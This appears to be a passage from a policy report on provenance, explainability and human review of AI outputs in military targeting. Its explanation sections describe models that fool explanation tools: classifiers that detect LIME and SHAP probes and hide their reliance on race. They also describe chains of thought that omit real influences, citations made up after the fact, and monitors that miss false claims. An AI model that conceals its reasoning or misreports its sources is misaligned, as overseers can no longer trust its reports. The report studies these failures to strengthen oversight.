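Too many alerts would overwhelm staff. If 400 target files depend on one image, reviewing each for half an hour would take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Staff who receive hundreds of warnings about spelling changes will soon ignore the one about a school. A force could limit holds to changes in location, function, age of evidence or the presence of civilians, and log minor edits without an alert.

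### The standards for human analysts

US intelligence agencies already have rules for showing where a claim in written analysis came from, and these largely predate AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets them out in directives, including *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203) and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206). Both date from January 2015, according to an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The right-hand column below lists suggested equivalents for AI outputs, which are not official rules.

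| What ODNI asks of analysts | Possible equivalent for a machine's output |
|---|---|
| Cite the most original usable source | Link to the image itself, not to a later report about it |
| Describe the source's age, quality and possible bias | Give the collection date and the model's known weaknesses |
| Say how likely the judgement is to be true | Give a probability that testers have checked against real outcomes |
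| Explain confidence in the basis for that judgement | State how much evidence there is and how well it suits this model |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Separate what the sensor measured from what the software inferred |
| Say how a judgement differs from earlier ones | Compare the result with earlier outputs and model versions |

ODNI's Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is an estimate of how probable something is, and confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. A detector might give the warehouse a score of 0.8 on both yesterday's picture and the 2016 one. Even if the score is well calibrated for what each picture shows, an analyst should have much less confidence in the older result as a guide to the building's present use. A folder with a single confidence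 field cannot record this difference.

In Directive 206, ODNI also strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of the sources as a whole, covering which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. This amounts to running the common-ancestor query by hand, and it depends on an analyst knowing where each report came from.

Some of the rules suit targeting badly. The rules cover only the types of product that agencies designate in consultation with ODNI, which need not include target files. Agencies must keep a record of a short-lived source, such as a chat transcript, for at least one year. If a product's judgements hold for a set period, they must keep such material for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The wrong description at Minab survived for about ten years after the school got its own entrance, longer than the rules require these records to be kept.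 In an urgent military operation, an agency may publish first and add sources within 30 days. In a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, sources added a month later would have come too late for decisions on most of the targets.

Another gap is that neither directive requires agencies to find everyone who relied on a judgement that was later corrected. Directive 203 requires authors to explain how a new judgement differs from what they published before, but this helps only people who read the new product.

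### Labels and citations for machine-made products

Readers need to know that a model was involved before they can ask for the model record. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Directive 505, directs agencies to inform recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources. The directive also calls for a central registry of models and for traceability between inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves agencies much discretion.

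The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels imagery products that no person has touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), Breaking Defense reported. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, suggested that it was the first US intelligence agency to use such a warning routinely. He said the president, the defence secretary and combatant commanders needed to understand the label, according to ExecutiveGov.

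The label gives a commander the important fact that no analyst has looked at the picture, but not the model version, the age of the image or the error rate. A label on a whole product can also be lost when someone copies one line into a target folder. If an analyst corrects a coordinate, a person has worked on the product, but the description of the building is still the software's. It would be safer to attach the label to each claim and note which parts a person has checked.

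A more detailed rule covers material from public and commercial sources, including commercial satellite images. ODNI signed a citation standard in December 2024 that covers generative AI and classification models, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research writes that the standard treats AI tools as sources, so analysts have to give enough detail for a reader to judge how far to trust them. For a vision model, this includes its training, its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes. Extending this standard to classified imagery would supply much of the data and model records described above.

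### Tamper-evident logs

A log is poor evidence if people can quietly rewrite it after a strike goes wrong. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Software computes a "hash" of each entry, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it. If an officer later changes entry 41 from "disputed" to "approved", its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. The officer could recalculate every later hash, so the force should regularly send the latest one to an outside body, such as an inspector general. A rewritten log would then not match the hash held there. This method can detect changes to existing entries, but not a statement that was false from the start or a telephone call that nobody logged.

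### Obstacles

Secrecy makes tracing difficult because the person who reads a target file may not be allowed to see its sources. ODNI lets agencies modify or remove sourcing in versions with a lower classification. Its *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for such versions at the lowest level that still protects sources, so more people can read the text, but its sourcing may be missing. AI adds to the problem. If a model might reveal secret data it has been exposed to, Directive 505 normally gives its outputs the highest classification of any of that data.

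Identifiers offer a partial solution. ODNI allows an unclassified source number to remain when the rest of the citation is removed. A reader could then see that Reports A and B both depend on item 5521 without learning that it is a satellite picture. Even this link can be sensitive, because an enemy who obtains two reports with the same source number may identify the informant if only one person could have known the facts in both.

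Allies may refuse to share even a number. If the allied service hides the origin of Report B, the backward query stops there, and a program that counts origins will count three sources when there are only two. The record should mark the origin as unknown, and staff should treat the report as possibly dependent on the others. Staff will sometimes undervalue good allied intelligence as a result, but allies can prevent this by confirming that their report does not rest on a particular image.

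Nobody may remember why an old database entry, say from the 1990s, describes a building as a barracks. If nobody linked the entry to its source, software can't reconstruct that link. Forces could mark old entries like this as having no known source and require new evidence before anyone uses them for a strike. That spreads the work over time, but in a crisis forces may need thousands of these entries at once.

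Vendors have reasons to keep training data and model details secret. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for a Canadian think tank, adds that off-the-shelf tools may come into use without adequate testing for military conditions. Staff can still do some tracing without the vendor's secrets. If the contract guarantees a fixed version number and notice of every update, they can find all the outputs of a faulty version and test that version on their own images. They still couldn't check whether two vendors trained on the same labelled pictures, so they would know less about whether one model is an independent check on another.

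Marijan also warns that too much openness could show attackers how to poison data or interfere with a system. She distinguishes openness towards a military's own operators from openness towards outsiders. The records described here are internal, so her warning is no reason to do without them, but a store listing every source and every model's weak points needs strong protection.

Text is easier to store than video. At 10 kilobytes per record, 5,000 outputs a day would take up about 18 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Drone video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so recording 1,000 hours a day would require about 820 terabytes a year. Keeping only 20 seconds around each of 5,000 daily flags would reduce that to about 23 terabytes, but the clips would miss later events, such as a child walking into view a minute after the flag.

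Automatic logging takes almost no staff time, but writing down reasons takes more. If reviewers spend one minute explaining each of 1,000 decisions a day, that adds up to about 17 hours, or two people's work. Vetting the same number of targets would take far longer. In dynamic targeting, however, a minute can be too long, and reviewers may just enter stock phrases.

### Limiting the duty by risk or phase

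These burdens have led to proposals to keep full records only where they matter most. Marijan sensibly expects stricter requirements for systems that support decisions on force than for recruitment software. Such a distinction is harder to make within targeting, because everything that contributes to a target file supports a possible use of force, including a search tool that an intelligence agency ran years earlier.

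The citation standard for open sources requires different levels of sourcing for different products. According to Pangea Research, a full assessment needs detailed sourcing, a daily media summary needs only source names, and an internal reference database needs good metadata but no formal citations. If armed forces applied the same levels to target data, their databases would have the least detailed records. Yet at Minab the wrong description was in a database, and every later product repeated it.

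Grading by phase has a similar weakness. A force could start full records only when somebody nominates a target, to avoid documenting thousands of sites that nobody will attack. But by then the software has finished much of its processing, and details such as the detector's score may be gone.

The record is better divided into what software can store and what people have to write. Software can save the source, date, version, settings and score of every output from the beginning with little effort. The amount of written explanation, source summary and independent checking can then depend on the risk, with the most for sites that are in towns or have old evidence. In urgent cases, reviewers could add their reasons within a day, but the automatic record would already exist when the commander decides.

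Saving an image's date and the model's version number doesn't change the model's output. Most of this record therefore avoids the loss of accuracy commonly cited as a reason to exempt some military AI from explanation. The concern is that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, so a strict rule could make targeting less accurate.

### What a complete record leaves unproven

Even if the warehouse's record has no gaps and the picture has the right coordinates, the building may not be an arms depot. The record would accurately show that an analyst, a detector and a driver led a targeteer to call it one, but all of them could have been wrong.

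An approval in the log also doesn't prove that anyone examined the evidence. Timestamps can reveal some reviews that were too short. A reviewer who opened a 40-page folder at 14:02:10 and approved it at 14:02:16 can't have read it. But if she kept it open for half an hour, she may have studied it or been doing something else. Written reasons don't prove that she examined the evidence either, since people can write a respectable justification after they have already decided.

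A full record can make a weak claim look stronger, because a folder with 30 linked sources looks thorough even if the sources are poor. The record is useful in practice for deciding what to investigate next. For the warehouse, the oldest link is a picture from 2016, and the only recent evidence is from a driver who saw crates but not what was in them. A commander who knows this can ask for a new picture and for a source who has been inside.

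## What explanation methods can and cannot show

A complete record for the warehouse shows that a detector gave the 2016 picture a score of 0.64. It doesn't show what in the picture produced that score, which a reviewer who doubts the result needs to know. Users at other stages have different questions and need different explanations.

| Stage | Typical question | An answer that would help |
|---|---|---|
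| Target development | Why did the software flag this building? | The parts of the picture that raised the score |
| Prioritisation | Why does this target rank above that one? | The weights, and a change that would reverse the order |
| Capabilities analysis | Why does the estimate say six deaths? | The assumed number of people inside, and the result for other numbers |
| Approval | How often are claims like this one wrong? | An error rate from tests on similar sites |
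| Execution | Would today's picture give the same answer? | A new run on new data |

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single result, from global ones, which cover a whole model. Staff working on one target folder mostly need local explanations. Developers looking for a fault that affects thousands of images also need global ones.

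### Why a system can be opaque

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), West Point law professor Scott Sullivan lists three kinds of opacity in AI systems. Somebody may be hiding how the system works, users may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the system may compute in a way that doesn't match human thinking. A security clearance can fix the first problem, training can reduce the second, and explanation methods are mainly for the third.

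Sullivan doubts that people can overcome the third kind. A neural network, the type of software behind most recent AI, may carry out millions of operations to produce one result, and he argues that a person could not make sense of them even with a full trace. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) distinguishes systems that are too large for anyone to follow in practice from those that may be impossible to understand even in principle.

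Engineers can't follow a billion multiplications, so most explanation methods don't trace a system's operations. An engineer can instead cover the lorries in a picture, for example, and see whether the score falls. Such methods give only a partial account of the system's behaviour, which can mislead, so each method needs its own test.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a detector's score. In one method, software covers a small square of the image, runs the detector again and records how far the score drops. It repeats this for every square and gives the brightest colours to those where the score dropped most. A faster method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

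A heat map shows which parts of an image the detector responded to. If the brightest area is a lorry, the reviewer can check that it is one. If it is a date stamp in the corner, the detector has probably learned something irrelevant, perhaps because most images of depots in its training data came from one satellite. But the map doesn't show what the detector responded to within an area. If a roof is bright on the map, the detector may have responded to the roof's shape, its colour or a shadow across it.

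Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known check on these maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in 2018. They replaced a trained model's learned values with random numbers, which left it unable to recognise anything. A map that reflects what the model has learned should then change completely. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. Other methods passed. The test is easy enough for a force to run on any tool it buys, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the model's learned values.

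### Feature attribution and the Shapley formula

Feature attribution divides a score among the features that contributed to it. Suppose a program scores buildings on two features, vehicles in the yard and a perimeter wall.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vehicles only | 0.40 |
| Wall only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The building in question has both, so its score is 0.70 higher than with neither. How much of that rise is due to the vehicles depends on which feature comes first. Adding vehicles to an empty, unwalled site raises the score by 0.30, but adding them to a walled one raises it by 0.60. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, averages over every possible order:

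φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the credit for feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum covers every group S of the other features, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, that share is always one half:

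- vehicles: ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.45
- wall: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.25

The two values add up to the full rise of 0.70. The method is attractive because it leaves none of the rise unassigned.

The values are easy to misread. Removing the vehicles would lower the score by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, although a reviewer might expect a drop of 0.45 because that is the vehicles' value. The vehicles alone add 0.30 and the other feature alone adds 0.10. Another 0.30 is added only when both are present, and the formula gives half of it to each. A reviewer who sees only the two values can't tell that the program depends heavily on the combination.

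Someone also has to decide what "no vehicles" means. It could be an empty yard, an average yard or a grey patch over the picture, and each choice can give different values. Computing time is another problem. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of those groups.

LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Long and colleagues note that the formula approximates the model only near the prediction being explained.

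A dishonest developer can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that based their answers on race when given real records. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of records, which often look unlike real data. The classifiers detected these copies and answered them using a harmless feature instead, so the tools reported that feature as the main reason. A force that buys a model and its explanations from one vendor could guard against this by running its own tests with realistic inputs.

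### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, to explain a script with a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs. When they changed only the names of the function's two inputs, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs, which is strong evidence that the original names had misled the model.

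Staff could test a machine-written target summary by deleting the sentence in which an earlier analyst called the building a depot, then regenerating the summary 30 times. If "depot" disappears from nearly all the new versions, the model was repeating the analyst and its summary is not a second opinion. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of testing, with 10 to 15 experiments for each behaviour, at about $1.90 per investigation, excluding the cost of running the tested model. Staff could afford that for a doubtful target, but they may not have enough computing time in dynamic targeting.

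Some tools explain a result by showing a change to the input that would reverse it. Images are hard to edit cleanly for this purpose. Software that removes lorries from a photograph may leave an unnatural patch, which may itself affect the detector's result. Several different changes may also reverse the same result, and if a tool displays only one, users may take it for the only reason.

### Similar past cases

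Some systems explain a result by showing the most similar past cases. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and software finds the stored images with the closest lists. The reviewer might then see five earlier sites that resemble the warehouse, with a note on what each turned out to be.

Showing analysts the stored sites that the software rates most similar to a possible target lets them make the comparison themselves. If it shows five sites, they may notice that all five were in desert, or that two were grain stores. However, the software may measure similarity by something trivial, such as the angle of the sun. The matches also depend on which sites are in the collection. If nine in ten are depots, even a poor match will usually be a depot. Civilian sites are likely to be missing, because forces seldom investigate places they didn't attack.

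### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read the whole calculation. Long and colleagues describe several, including short lists of if-then rules and scoring systems that add up points. Many rankings and harm estimates could use such models. For example, a ranking program could multiply a target's importance by 0.5, its urgency by 0.3 and the confidence in its identification by 0.2, then add the results.

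| Target | Importance | Urgency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.698 |
| Radar station | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.690 |

The targeteer can see that the warehouse ranks higher because of its supposed importance, and only by 0.008. If the first two weights were both 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, the radar station would lead by 0.70 to 0.648. Whoever set the weights should be able to explain their choice.

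A harm estimate can be just as easy to follow. If it assumes that ten people are inside and that each has a 60 per cent chance of dying, the result is six deaths. With 40 people inside, the result is 24. The weaponeer can see that the estimate depends on the number of occupants and check that number with whoever supplied it.

Caruana and colleagues showed the value of a readable model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real in the data, but it arose because hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, so using it to send them home would have been dangerous. Doctors could see the rule and remove it, whereas it could have gone unnoticed in a large neural network.

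A readable model still depends on its inputs. A rule such as "guards and an earth bank mean a depot" is easy to follow, but the claim that guards are present may come from another neural network whose output is still opaque. The design still helps, because an analyst can check a picture for guards more easily than judge directly whether it shows a depot.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for any answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Neither text is a log of the model's calculations. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the answer, and researchers test this by changing something that should affect the answer.

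*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the faithfulness of chains of thought by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. Some hints said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and others said that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Across 12 models with publicly available weights, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and was not strongly related to their size.

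Models were least likely to mention the hints that most resemble the contents of a target folder. They mentioned a hint citing their own earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent of cases, and one citing the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent. A folder that already calls the warehouse an arms depot, perhaps on a senior analyst's authority, contains both kinds of hint.

Users may also see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An analyst who receives only the final answer will usually not learn what influenced it, so a force should keep the chain of thought if the vendor provides it.

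These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints in 39 per cent of cases. Young found 74.8 per cent, and he suggests this is partly because his hints were more explicit. Classifying his data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. The experiment shows that models often leave out a real influence on their answers, but its rates can't be applied to other models or tasks.

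There is also evidence in favour of stated reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next one. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Other models played the observer, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

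gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations carried information about how they decide. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

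The results of the two experiments are compatible because an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well and still omit the one improper influence on a particular answer. When that answer concerns a target, the omitted influence may be the most important thing to know.

Researchers disagree about whether a model describes its own behaviour more accurately than another model can. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations improved predictions of their behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how they would respond to edited prompts, and found that neither predicted its own responses better than the other model did when trained on the same data. The two studies used different tasks, and neither tested targeting. Staff can avoid relying on either kind of explanation by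 editing the prompt and running the model again, which tests its behaviour directly.

### Whether a model used the source it cites

A reviewer who opens a cited passage can check whether it supports the sentence, but this does not show whether the model used the passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small language model five passages and had it answer a question with citations. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

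Citations moved in this way for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent in a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained further to answer correctly did about the same or slightly worse. The test measures how easily shared wording attracts a citation, so it does not directly count false citations in normal use. Larger models may do better.

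van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a likely reason. They identified the parts of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that produce citations and found that these rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Reports about one village repeat the same names constantly, so a targeting summary could easily cite the wrong one. A better check is to remove the cited report and run the summary again. If the claim survives unchanged, it came from another report or from the model's training, or the model made it up.

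### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers have also tried to examine the model's calculation directly instead of relying on its stated reasons. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for describing these activations in words. One model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild.

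Such descriptions can reveal information missing from the model's answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer a writer's native language, a writer's age group and the period of a book. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

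The descriptions also contain invented details. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that with more of the standard training, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but included more unsupported claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these claims are hard to spot. In 320 comparisons, a monitoring model always preferred the true description to descriptions of other activations. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the true description containing one to four false claims, the model preferred the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

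Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), claims about general themes hold up more often than specific ones, so a description that mentions "military storage" would deserve more trust than one that mentions "artillery shells in the north building".

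Even accurate descriptions of a model's activations may not explain its answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model a transcript and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change the tested model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including these descriptions. The score was how often the predictor rated a true claim above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the settings tried on Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into a model, so they are more promising for developers searching for hidden faults than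 for an analyst who wants to know why a summary contains the word "depot".

### Calibration as a partial substitute

A commander may care more about how often such answers are right than about why the system gave one. Testers can assess this by measuring the system's calibration. They collect outputs they can check for correctness, group them by stated confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its success rate.

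| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 200 (50%) | 5 points |
| 75% | 400 | 240 (60%) | 15 points |
| 95% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 15 points |

The usual summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 15, or 11 points. Staff can correct for such errors by reading 95 per cent as 80, without knowing how the model works. Confirming which outputs were correct is more difficult. With 100 confirmed cases in a group, testers can estimate a success rate of 80 per cent only to within about 8 points.

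Wood makes a related argument that soldiers who can predict when a weapon will and won't work may not need to know why it behaves as it does. He thinks explanations mainly help designers and fault investigators, and he worries that they could become a formality. His argument is persuasive for a radar-homing missile, which uses clear criteria and little or no AI. It is weaker for target development, where a reviewer has to accept or reject a claim about one particular building. If 20 of 100 claims made at 80 per cent confidence are wrong, calibration does not help the reviewer find them.

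A system's stated confidence can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular type of place. Suppose two thirds of its claims concern open country and are right 95 per cent of the time, while the rest concern towns and are right half the time. Overall, 80 per cent of the claims are right. If the system states 80 per cent confidence in every claim, it will pass the test despite being far too confident about towns. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each type of place.

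Calibration also fails when conditions change. Suppose testers calibrated a detector on a set of sites, half of them military, and it now gives a site an 80 per cent probability of being military. At that score, the evidence multiplies the odds that the site is military by four. In the earlier example region, where only 2 per cent of sites are military, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 8 per cent (odds of 4 to 49). Staff can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in wartime they may have to guess it.

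An enemy can cause the same failure deliberately. Suppose a detector flags 100 sites at 80 per cent confidence and 80 are real. If the enemy then builds 100 decoys that get the same score, only 80 of the 200 flags, or 40 per cent, will be right. Tests run before the decoys existed can't reveal this drop.

### The trade-off between accuracy and explicability

Sullivan reports a belief among AI researchers that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, but notes that opaque models may or may not perform better.

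Whether a simple model can match a complex one depends on the data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models often do when the inputs are meaningful categories. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as a commercial program called COMPAS. Rankings and some harm estimates use inputs of this kind, so armed forces should demand strong evidence before they accept an opaque system for either. But neural networks recognise objects in raw images far better than any short list of rules about pixels could.

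Heat maps, Shapley values and other methods applied after a model produces its output may give wrong explanations, but they don't reduce the model's accuracy because they don't change the model. Language models are an exception, because asking for reasons can affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking for an explanation made models less accurate. Staff could get the answer first and ask for reasons separately, but those reasons might then be made up to justify the answer.

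For targeting, it is more useful to compare models by the errors that remain after review. Suppose an opaque model makes 80 errors in 1,000 flags and a readable one makes 100. If reviewers catch a quarter of the opaque model's errors and half of the readable model's, 60 errors remain with the opaque model and 50 with the readable one. If they catch the same share of both, the opaque model still leaves fewer errors. The next section looks at whether explanations help reviewers catch more errors.

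### An explained output can rest on a false input

At Minab, even an accurate explanation would not have exposed the wrong database entry. Heat maps and Shapley values cannot expose this kind of error either. If someone files a picture of the next village in the warehouse's folder, the heat map will still highlight the lorries in the picture, and the Shapley values will be the same as if it had been filed correctly.

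Suppose a good explanation leaves a reviewer 90 per cent sure that the detector read the picture correctly, but there is only an 80 per cent chance that the picture is current and shows the right building. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 72 per cent. A perfect explanation would raise that only to 80 per cent. A new picture with confirmed coordinates would raise it to 90 per cent without any further explanation of the detector.

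An explanation still helps the reviewer decide what to check. If it attributes most of the score to the lorries, the reviewer can look up when the satellite photographed them, find out whether another sensor detected them, and ask someone who has been there what the lorries were carrying.

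## How human reviewers treat machine recommendations

Records and explanations help only if reviewers use them to check an output. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people do this or simply accept the output. Most of their participants have been students or online volunteers.

### Telling good outputs from bad

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Both have to be measured, because a suspicious reviewer may reject correct advice along with the wrong. If software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects them all avoids the 20 wrong ones but also rejects the 80 right ones.

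| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects a quarter at random | 5 | 20 | 65 |
| Checks the evidence | 15 | 8 | 87 |

The second reviewer catches some errors but makes fewer correct decisions than someone who never looks. In targeting, a wrong acceptance is worse than a wrong rejection because it can kill civilians. If it counts as five times worse, the first reviewer's mistakes add up to 100 points, the second's to 95 and the third's to 33. With this weighting, random suspicion lowers the total slightly, and checking lowers it far more.

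*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked an error of omission.

The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than human judgment. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

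Anchoring is a more general effect, in which the first figure or description people see pulls their later estimates towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. A reviewer who reads "arms depot" before opening the picture may be anchored in the same way, whether a machine or a colleague wrote the label.

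### Simulated strikes with random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simulated drone mission around a memory task. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the destruction a drone strike causes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

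The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
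| Decisions to fire or withdraw that reversed the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online group performed worse than chance. The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine showed its advice as text, compared with 67.9 per cent with the humanoid version.

The participants had some reason to defer. They were only moderately confident in their first answers, they got no feedback, and the online group rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. They also showed some judgement, since they were more likely to change a first answer if it was wrong. But they missed a clue in how often the robot disagreed with them. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and an adviser 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, they should disagree in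 about 32 per cent of cases. If they disagree in half, one of them is doing no better than chance. A targeting staff could track the rate of disagreement without knowing which answers were correct.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Participants also had nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a rushed decision about a moving vehicle than to one about a warehouse, where the reviewer can ask for another picture.

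### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch to it. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

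People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after 20 per cent of AI suggestions. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so 25 per cent is not an error rate. Harder rounds raised the switching rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

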